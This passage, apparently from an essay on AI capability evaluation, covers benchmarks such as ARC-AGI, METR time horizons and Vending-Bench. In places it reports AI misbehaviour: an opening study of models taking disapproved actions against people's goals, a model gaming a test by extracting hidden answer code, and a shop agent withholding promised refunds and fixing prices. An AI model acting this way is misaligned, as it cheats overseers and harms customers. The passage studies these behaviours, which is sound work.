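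They varied 12 features of these situations independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system that was pursuing a goal, such as whether the disapproved action would actually work. The other six were non-strategic, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature multiplied the odds of the behaviour:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\,b + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{12}}$$

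Here p is the probability of the behaviour, b is a baseline and each c is the effect of one feature. Doubling the odds would raise a probability from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained the behaviour about equally well. The strategic features would have explained more if the models were determined schemers, and almost nothing if they were purely erratic. Even the strategic share may overstate the evidence that the models have goals of their own. One of the features with the largest effects was whether the prompt gave the model a goal, and a model that responds to this may simply be following instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their division of the features is a judgement call.

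The study also can't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. It almost never occurred in the first versions of the tests, so the researchers changed the situations until it did. They tried these changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features to avoid biasing the comparison.

If greater skill led to goals, strategic features should matter more in more capable models. The researchers found no such trend overall. More capable models did tend to respond more strongly to conflicts between their goals and people's, though individual models varied a lot. This tendency is worth checking in newer models, preferably with goals that the prompt doesn't supply.

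## Tests that use unfamiliar tasks and controls

A correct answer doesn't show how a system reached it. Evaluators can find out by changing the conditions of a test so that rival explanations of a success predict different results. Psychologists have done this with animals for over a century, and their standard example is a German horse called Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse named Hans was famous for doing arithmetic, reading clocks, recognising playing cards and naming composers, all by tapping a hoof. Observers at first suspected that his trainer was giving him the answers. But Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official study that year declared his abilities genuine, as Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

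When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used questioners who didn't know the answers, Hans could no longer answer correctly. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that Hans kept tapping until the questioner's expression changed, which happened at the right number. People did this without meaning to, and Pfungst couldn't stop doing it even when he tried.

Sending the trainer away had also been a control, but it only ruled out a trick by one man. It left the real cue in place, because every other questioner gave it too. A good control starts from a specific cheaper explanation, meaning one that requires less ability than the impressive one, and creates a condition in which that explanation fails. With some invented probabilities of a correct answer, the logic looks like this:

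| | Questioner knows the answer | Questioner doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Hans can calculate | 95% | 95% |
| Hans reads faces | 95% | 10% |

Suppose an observer thinks the two explanations are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, correct answers won't change that if the questioner knows the answer, no matter how many Hans gives. When the questioner doesn't know the answer, one correct answer raises the probability that Hans can calculate to 90%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 5%.

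Controls can also be flawed. In 2007, researchers showed babies a puppet that struggled up a hill, with one character pushing it up and another pushing it down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kindness. In 2012, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the babies preferred the hinderer. The first team replied that the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

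Mitchell wants AI researchers to argue through experiments in the same way. This would be difficult because that exchange took 17 years, and a language model is out of date within a year.

### Changing what shouldn't matter

For a language model, the cheaper explanation of a right answer is often that the training data contained something very similar. Evaluators can test this by changing details that make no difference to anyone who understands the question. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with school mathematics problems. In one of their problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The last change in this table is theirs, and the other two illustrate their method:

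| Change | Right answer | Revealing mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 | |
| Oliver becomes Amina | 190 | any other number |
| 37 kiwis on Friday and 62 on Saturday | 37 + 62 + 74 = 173 | 190, the remembered answer |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 | 185 |

GSM-Symbolic tested language models on altered versions of grade-school math problems. In one problem that asked for a total number of kiwis, some models subtracted the kiwis described as small, although these still counted toward the total. Adding irrelevant clauses like this description lowered scores by up to 65 percentage points, and by about 17 points for o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model tested. Changing the numbers lowered scores less, and changing the names had an even smaller effect.

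The models that answered 185 seem to have assumed that they should use every number in the question. Many schoolchildren do the same when they are told how many sheep and goats are on a ship and asked for the captain's age: they add up the animals. The mistake is therefore good evidence that the models took a shortcut, but it does little to show that machines lack understanding in a way that people don't.

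Mitchell and Martha Lewis altered a different kind of puzzle, on which GPT-3 had reportedly matched or beaten people. In the original version, if *abc* changes to *abd*, then *pqrs* should change to *pqrt*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. The altered puzzles specify an unfamiliar alphabet. If *s* and *t* trade places, for example, *pqrt* should change to *pqrs*, because *s* now follows *t*. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

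This result also had a simpler explanation. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had reported GPT-3's original success, argued that the new alphabets required careful counting of letter positions, which language models did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people, which suggests that its earlier errors came from miscounting rather than from misunderstanding the analogy.

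Newer models are much less likely to fail when a familiar problem is altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, did nearly as well on planning problems when random strings replaced the familiar names. Evaluators now learn more from asking a set of altered questions repeatedly than from asking a single one.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined altered questions with repetition. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

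The Google researchers wrote the original questions in May and June 2026. They kept a question only if it was simple, needed no expertise and would make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five leading models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. To check that the questions were easy, the researchers required at least three of four people to answer each original correctly, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

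If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, independently each time, two ways of scoring four tries give very different results:

$$\text{right at least once} = 1-(1-p)^4, \qquad \text{right every time} = p^4$$

With p at 90%, these come to 99.99% and 66%. The first measures a model's ceiling and the second its floor. The exam's strictest score requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in all. The five best of 18 models scored as follows:

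| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly on one try | 96–98% |
| Families solved at least once in four tries | 100% |
| Families with all 16 answers correct | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score of 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, but it could solve nearly 99% of families at least once, almost the same share as the top model.

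The fall from about 97% to 86% sounds alarming, but it is smaller than chance alone would produce. If a model made mistakes at random on 3% of its answers, it would get all 16 right only

$$0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$$

of the time. Mistakes must therefore cluster in certain families, which is better news for users than it seems. Someone can learn to avoid a kind of question that a model often gets wrong, but can't avoid mistakes that might happen anywhere.

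Most of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). More reasoning time helped far less with pictures than with text, perhaps because reasoning can't recover a detail the model missed.

The exam's makers chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is worse than the best models. People might still be more consistent than models across all 16 answers, but the single-attempt figure doesn't measure that.

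### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Even a varied set of easy questions draws on skills that a model may have practised at enormous length. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, relative to three things:

- **Priors (P):** how much of the solution the system had before it started learning.
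- **Experience (E):** how much relevant information it took in while learning.
- **Generalisation difficulty (GD):** how far the test goes beyond the situations it learned from.

His full formula also weights tasks by their importance and considers every course of training that would produce the required skill. Without those details, it is roughly

$$I \approx \underset{\text{tasks } T}{\text{average}}\;\frac{GD_T}{P_T+E_T}$$

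Suppose two programs reach the same level at a new card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so a conventional test would rank them equal. One began with few built-in rules (P = 0.1) and learned quickly (E = 0.2), so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other began with a large library of card strategies (P = 0.5) and practised heavily (E = 0.7), so it scores 0.6/(0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5.

Chollet measured all three terms by the length of computer programs. The generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the shortest full solution that is missing from the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly. It is 0 if the training program already solves the test, and close to 1 if almost nothing in that program helps. AlphaZero's skill at chess comes from enormous experience of positions much like the ones it later meets, so its score for chess would be low.

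No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system. The formula is still useful for designing tests. A fair test should give everyone the same starting knowledge and very little practice, then set problems that practice alone can't solve.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, on this plan. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. The tasks assume only "core knowledge", such as the concepts of objects, symmetry, and inside versus outside, which people have without special schooling.

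ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in one task. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The table draws on the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Mitchell's account, and Faisal's (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | a few minutes a game |
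| Early AI score | 20% (2020 contest winner) | 24% (2025 contest winner) | below 1% |
| Later AI score | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, 2024) | 91% (2026 contest winner) | 70% or 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

The foundation describes the later tests as 100% solvable by people. This means some of the people who tried each task solved it, though a typical person might not solve them all. The foundation checked the ARC-AGI-2 tasks with more than 400 untrained participants.

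In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action, including clicking on a cell and undoing a move. The game doesn't explain what the actions do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To keep the games different from one another, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and still be less than half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar.

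To rule out luck, the designers also had a program press buttons at random up to a million times and required that it never beat any level after the first.

The score rewards efficiency as well as success. As *Schema* (2026) explains, it compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed on first meeting the game, and the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. If people needed h actions and the system needs a, the score for a completed level is roughly

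$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A system that needs 40 actions where people needed 20 gets 25% of the marks, and one that needs 200 gets 1%. A very low score can therefore reflect slow solutions as well as failures.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best score on the games reserved for official tests of commercial models rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

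### What a high ARC score shows

The gap between Astra's two scores started an argument about whether the model deserved credit for the achievement. Both scores came from the same model in different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Constantin (2026) attributes the achievement to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

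That goes too far. The adapter contains no information about the games, and people who play them also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness removes that memory, so it may be fair for comparing companies' models with one another, but it is a poor way to compare them with people. Claude Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness in December, scoring 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%.

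Some harnesses supply part of the solution. Zeng and colleagues instructed models to write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan inside it. With this human-supplied strategy, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 99% on the public games, with Claude Fable 5 as a fallback on the games that went badly. Astra seems to have needed less of this help. ARC Prize found that Astra turned games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

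Another dispute concerns practice, because a developer can have a model generate puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that a Gemini 3 model correctly matched colours to the numbers in an ARC task, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or said which colour each number stood for.

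The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game, whereas Chollet's definition counts all relevant experience, including training. A model that had practised on a million similar games would look highly efficient by the score but much less so by the definition. The test therefore depends on its games being unlike anything in training, so the foundation wants the private games to differ in kind from the public ones. Its checks compare the games with existing video games and with one another, but they can't cover games that a developer generates in private.

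A model can also get a right answer on ARC by using the wrong rule. Mitchell's group gave three reasoning models, including o3, simpler grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as apply it. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the other rules fitted the examples without capturing the intended concept.

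Even so, the 2026 results are better evidence of general agency than a victory at chess or Go. Nobody told Astra the rules, the goal or what each action did, and it worked them out more efficiently than most people. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers see the same abilities, namely working out a goal, planning, memory and exploration, behind that year's mathematical results. But every game has a hidden winning condition, waits for the player to move and takes about 20 minutes at most. The foundation is now designing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

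### Matching abilities to demands

ARC is an attempt to find tasks that reveal general ability. Evaluators can also start from a task they care about and identify the abilities it requires. The ADeLe Team rates questions on 18 scales, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. Experts wrote a guide to the levels of each scale. A question's ratings make up its demand profile.

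To build a model's ability profile, the team plots how often the model succeeds at each level of demand on each scale. Success usually falls as demand rises, and the team takes the level where it drops to 50% as the model's ability on that scale. Suppose a model can handle reasoning up to level 4 but chemistry only up to level 2. Unlike a single average score, the profile lets evaluators predict that the model will probably fail a question that needs level 3 in both, and see that chemistry is the reason.

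The team tested whether these profiles could predict which questions 15 models would get right. They measured this with AUROC, which is how often a question that a model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
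| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Across all 15 models, moving to unfamiliar tasks lowered ADeLe's AUROC by only about 0.03. The second premise of the skill-to-agency inference concerns how well success on one task predicts success on another. ADeLe replaces a general yes or no with a separate prediction for each question. But AUROC only measures ranking, so a predicted 90% chance of success could be far too optimistic even if the questions are ranked in the right order.

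The team also used the scales to find tests with misleading names, by comparing what 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with what their questions demanded. The best match was 40%, for a science benchmark called SciBench. Nine of the 14 had no overlap, including the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Strict criteria for a match are probably part of the reason the overlap was so low, but the result is consistent with the weak validation that Bean, Kearns and colleagues found in their review of benchmarks.

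The team argues less convincingly that a jagged profile is inconsistent with finding only one to three general factors. All the models can share a weakness, such as difficulty reading clocks, and still produce a strong general factor. The team's better objection is that factor analysis misses any ability that every model has or every model lacks, because the models don't differ on it. Rating the tasks themselves avoids this problem.

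The published ADeLe results cover models from 2025 or earlier and questions answered in text. The team hopes to extend the method to images and robots.

### When a failure has a cheaper explanation

Controls are just as useful for interpreting failures. In early experiments on whether dogs can keep track of hidden objects, researchers put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so researchers concluded that dogs couldn't track hidden objects. Later work showed that the container was distracting them, and other tests suggest that dogs can track hidden objects. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, use this case to warn against underrating AI systems.

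Language models can fail at arithmetic because of how the digits reach them. They read text in chunks called tokens, which may be whole words or common numbers such as 100. In a sum like 100100100 + 999999, the tokens may not line up with the columns a person would add. Models do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

Firestone's 2020 paper on performance and competence gives three rules for comparing people and machines fairly:

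- **Limit machines like humans.** Human vision is sharp only in the centre. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues designed adversarial images against classifiers whose input they had blurred in a similar way, and the images also fooled people who saw them very briefly.
- **Limit humans like machines.** A classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels and can't reply that it sees a smudge that looks slightly like an armadillo. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou asked people to guess which label a machine would choose for strange images, they often guessed correctly.
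- **Fit the task to each.** People can recognise surprisingly small pieces of a picture but fail if the piece shrinks a little more. Machines seemed to lack this sudden drop until Christina Funke and colleagues tested them on pieces chosen to suit machines.

The third rule supports letting a model keep its reasoning between moves in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of long histories. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from about 13% to 38%. The original score partly measured how well the model could play while repeatedly losing its reasoning and early history.

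Someone can blame any failure on poor elicitation by suggesting that a better prompt would have worked, and this is impossible to refute in general. The explanation deserves weight when someone identifies a specific obstacle and removing it raises the score, as it did here.

Samuel Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) describes how people also underrate AI by citing old failures as if they applied to current systems. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Other researchers kept citing this as a weakness of language technology after newer systems, built differently, had largely overcome it. Bowman argues that such claims leave society unprepared for the effects of capable AI, and that researchers who make them lose credibility when they have a real danger to report.

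The most heated recent argument over a failure began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make steadily harder, such as the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes

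$$2^n-1$$

moves, and the models had to list every one. Beyond a certain number of disks, their accuracy collapsed to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they had room for more. Supplying the correct procedure in the prompt didn't help.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a partly joking paper written with the model Claude Opus. The paper raised three objections. Solving the puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and at about ten tokens a move, listing them all would take far more than the 64,000 tokens a model could write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the study marked models wrong for not solving them. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, they wrote one.

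The river-crossing objection is decisive for the puzzles it covers. The objection about length is weaker, because the models were already failing at around ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves and only about 10,000 tokens. But a list of that length also demands extreme consistency. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete it without a mistake only

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 36\%$$

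of the time. The Apple team had no human comparison, and most people who know the procedure would also slip somewhere in a thousand handwritten moves.

Solution length doesn't explain every failure, though. One model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a solvable river-crossing puzzle that needed 11. It had probably seen far more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training, so this contrast is better evidence that the model depends on familiar material than the collapse that made the paper famous.

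## Tests that use long, open-ended work

The games in ARC-AGI-3 last at most about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether a system can keep a project going for a week. More time can also reverse a ranking. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the leading agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). An evaluator who relied on the two-hour scores would have made the wrong choice for a week-long job.

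Some evaluators give a system a goal, tools and plenty of time. The system has to deal with the consequences of its early mistakes, so these tests measure how well it recovers from setbacks, which a quiz can't do.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known test of this kind produces a single number, the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert takes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

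METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluators get the number:

1. They pay skilled professionals to attempt each task and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.
2. They run the AI agent on each task six times and check the runs for cheating.
3. They fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.

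If t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

An imaginary agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7 would have these chances:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

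Its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes, so an employer who needs reliable work should consider tasks much shorter than the headline horizon.

A model can have a 50% success rate at a given task length because it reliably completes some tasks and reliably fails others. GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it was expected to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The curve of success rate against task length can therefore be smooth even when a model's results vary widely between tasks of similar length.

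*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The shorter doubling time raises yearly growth from a little over threefold to about tenfold.

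Higher reliability shortens the week a great deal. Margondai and colleagues cite Toby Ord's finding that METR's earlier data fit a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task's length. The chance of success is then

$$2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 13-hour tasks and 99% of 35-minute tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more short tasks.

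### How firm the number is

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the human times were treated, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28–47%.

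Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

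Cheating can matter more than any of this. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depended on how METR counted such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
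| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR trusts none of these numbers. Finding a hidden answer takes initiative and some technical skill, so the cheating is evidence of a kind of agency, but it doesn't show that the model could have done the work. A test that checked only the final output would have counted the cheating as a success.

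### Software tasks with automatic grading

The more basic objection is that most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes how optimists have treated METR's chart as proof that artificial general intelligence is close, while worriers have treated it as proof that the apocalypse is near. Both groups infer general agency from skill at software tasks, as others have from skill at chess.

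METR warns against assuming that a model's time horizon in software applies to other fields. Horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates, but from very different levels. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, are 40 to 100 times shorter than for work in text. If that ratio still held, a model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour for visual computer use. The estimate comes from older models, so the gap may have narrowed.

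Automatic grading also makes agents look more capable than they are. METR found that agents' success fell substantially when people judged the whole result rather than whether it passed the tests. In a separate study that Kapoor and colleagues cite, software maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that passed the tests.

The human times can also make AI look more capable than it is, because METR's professionals start each task without prior context, as a new employee would. Someone who knows the project might finish an "eight-hour" task much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can replace a day of an experienced employee's work.

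*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's time horizons with those that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR values from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Company researchers may also save their hardest problems for the models, and their familiarity with the work makes each task look shorter. Even if these issues accounted for a factor of five, a large gap would remain.

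In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues addressed part of the objection by adding longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that need judgement. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The result on evaluation designs would be stronger evidence with a human comparison, since METR's employees might reject most outsiders' designs too. But it fits the two failed research papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, where agents also did the technical work well but made poor choices about what to do.

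### Running a simulated shop

METR's tasks end when the agent submits an answer, but a business keeps running, and small mistakes can build up for months. Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Each job is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them all sensibly over time.

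Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Every model tested had runs in which it got stuck in a loop. In one, the model decided that it had closed the business and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. These failures had no clear relationship to the models' memory limits, as Margondai and colleagues note, so running out of room for records doesn't explain them.

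Short tests can't detect this failure, because a run that later fails looks like a good one in its first weeks. The average balance also hides it. An owner would probably prefer the person, who made $844, to a manager that occasionally calls the FBI, even if that manager usually makes more.

Later models are much steadier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a second version of the test, which lasts a simulated year. Andon Labs also reported that the model had promised customers refunds it never paid and had fixed prices with competitors. The score is the bank balance, which includes that money, so it shows that the model can pursue profit over a long period but not whether anyone would want it to run their shop. The prompt also supplied the goal, so the result is good evidence that the model can plan, but not that it has goals of its own.

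Anthropic and Andon Labs tested the idea in real offices with Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop with real stock and customers. Kapoor and colleagues report that the second phase made a weekly profit and fixed the faults of the first, but people talked the agent into giving away its inventory. In 2025 the news site Futurism reported that an Anthropic model running a vending machine had gone bankrupt after ordering a PlayStation 5 and live fish. Simulated customers in Vending-Bench buy according to a formula, so the benchmark does not test how an agent handles requests for free goods.

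### Tests of paid work

Evaluators can also get realistic tasks from work that somebody has already paid for. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, contains 240 projects by freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Human reviewers compare an agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%).

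OpenAI's GDPval, from around the same time, seems to give a different result. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compared models' work with human experts' work without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the tasks.

The two numbers are compatible because the tests measure different things. GDPval tasks come with the materials and require a defined product, often a document. A Remote Labor Index project may need a dozen files in different formats that all work together, and one corrupt video can make the whole delivery worthless. Reviewers also judge the work by different standards, since a client can reject work that is better than a competitor's. Someone could quote the GDPval result to argue that AI is close to replacing office workers, or the Remote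 Labor Index result to argue the opposite.

Both of these results are from 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

This doesn't contradict the strong general factor in benchmark scores. That factor can help an employer pick the best of six candidates, but it can't show that the best one is good enough.

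### A ladder of agent failures

A success rate doesn't show why agents fail. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tried to find out by reading the records of failed runs. They built a simulated online shop for computer parts, with customers, orders and support tickets, and gave models 150 customer support tasks. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them in December 2025. The researchers sorted the failures into five levels:

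| Level | Ability | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using tools | Entering "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID |
| 2 | Planning | Searching orders by product name without first looking up the product's ID |
| 3 | Adapting | Reporting that the shop doesn't sell "Vortex Labs" cards, because the database spells it "VortexLabs" |
| 4 | Staying grounded | Searching August 2024 when the prompt gives the date as September 2025 |
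| 5 | Common sense | Not seeing that a refund request for a delivered package is a return |

Weaker models mostly failed at the first two levels and stronger ones at the last two. The third level comes closest to capturing what separates agency from search within a fixed problem. Several models made the right series of tool calls for the graphics cards, got an empty result and accepted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched another way. A planning test that guarantees the outcome of every action would have scored these models the same.

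The ladder is less well supported as a theory of how abilities develop. A model that can't use the search tool never reaches the ticket that calls for common sense, so failures at the first level hide any at the fifth. Evaluators would therefore see weaknesses in much the same order even if models acquired all five abilities at once. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that the levels overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, failed at level 4 by inventing a customer's email address, then succeeded at level 3 by recovering when the search returned nothing.

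The researchers work for Surge AI, which designed the shop for training agents as well as testing them. As with other good tests, once developers train models on simulated shops, a high score will show only that a model can run such shops.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks both overstate and understate ability. They overstate it because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, and because test designers remove the complications of real work. They understate it because a CAPTCHA or usage limit may stop an agent that could otherwise do the job, and because nobody can afford to spend $20,000 on each of several hundred questions.

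One proposed way to test agents is to give them a small number of long tasks in the real world. People may step in when something unrelated to the ability being tested blocks the agent. The evaluators then read the agent's logs closely instead of calculating an average score.

In the first test, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides the programming, which was the easy part, the agent had to handle security certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and wait for a reviewer. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

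People stepped in five times. Apple's rules or the evaluators' safeguards required some of these interventions, and a software crash caused another. The agent was at fault only once, when it lost track of login details it had been given. After being prompted, it found another way to log in.

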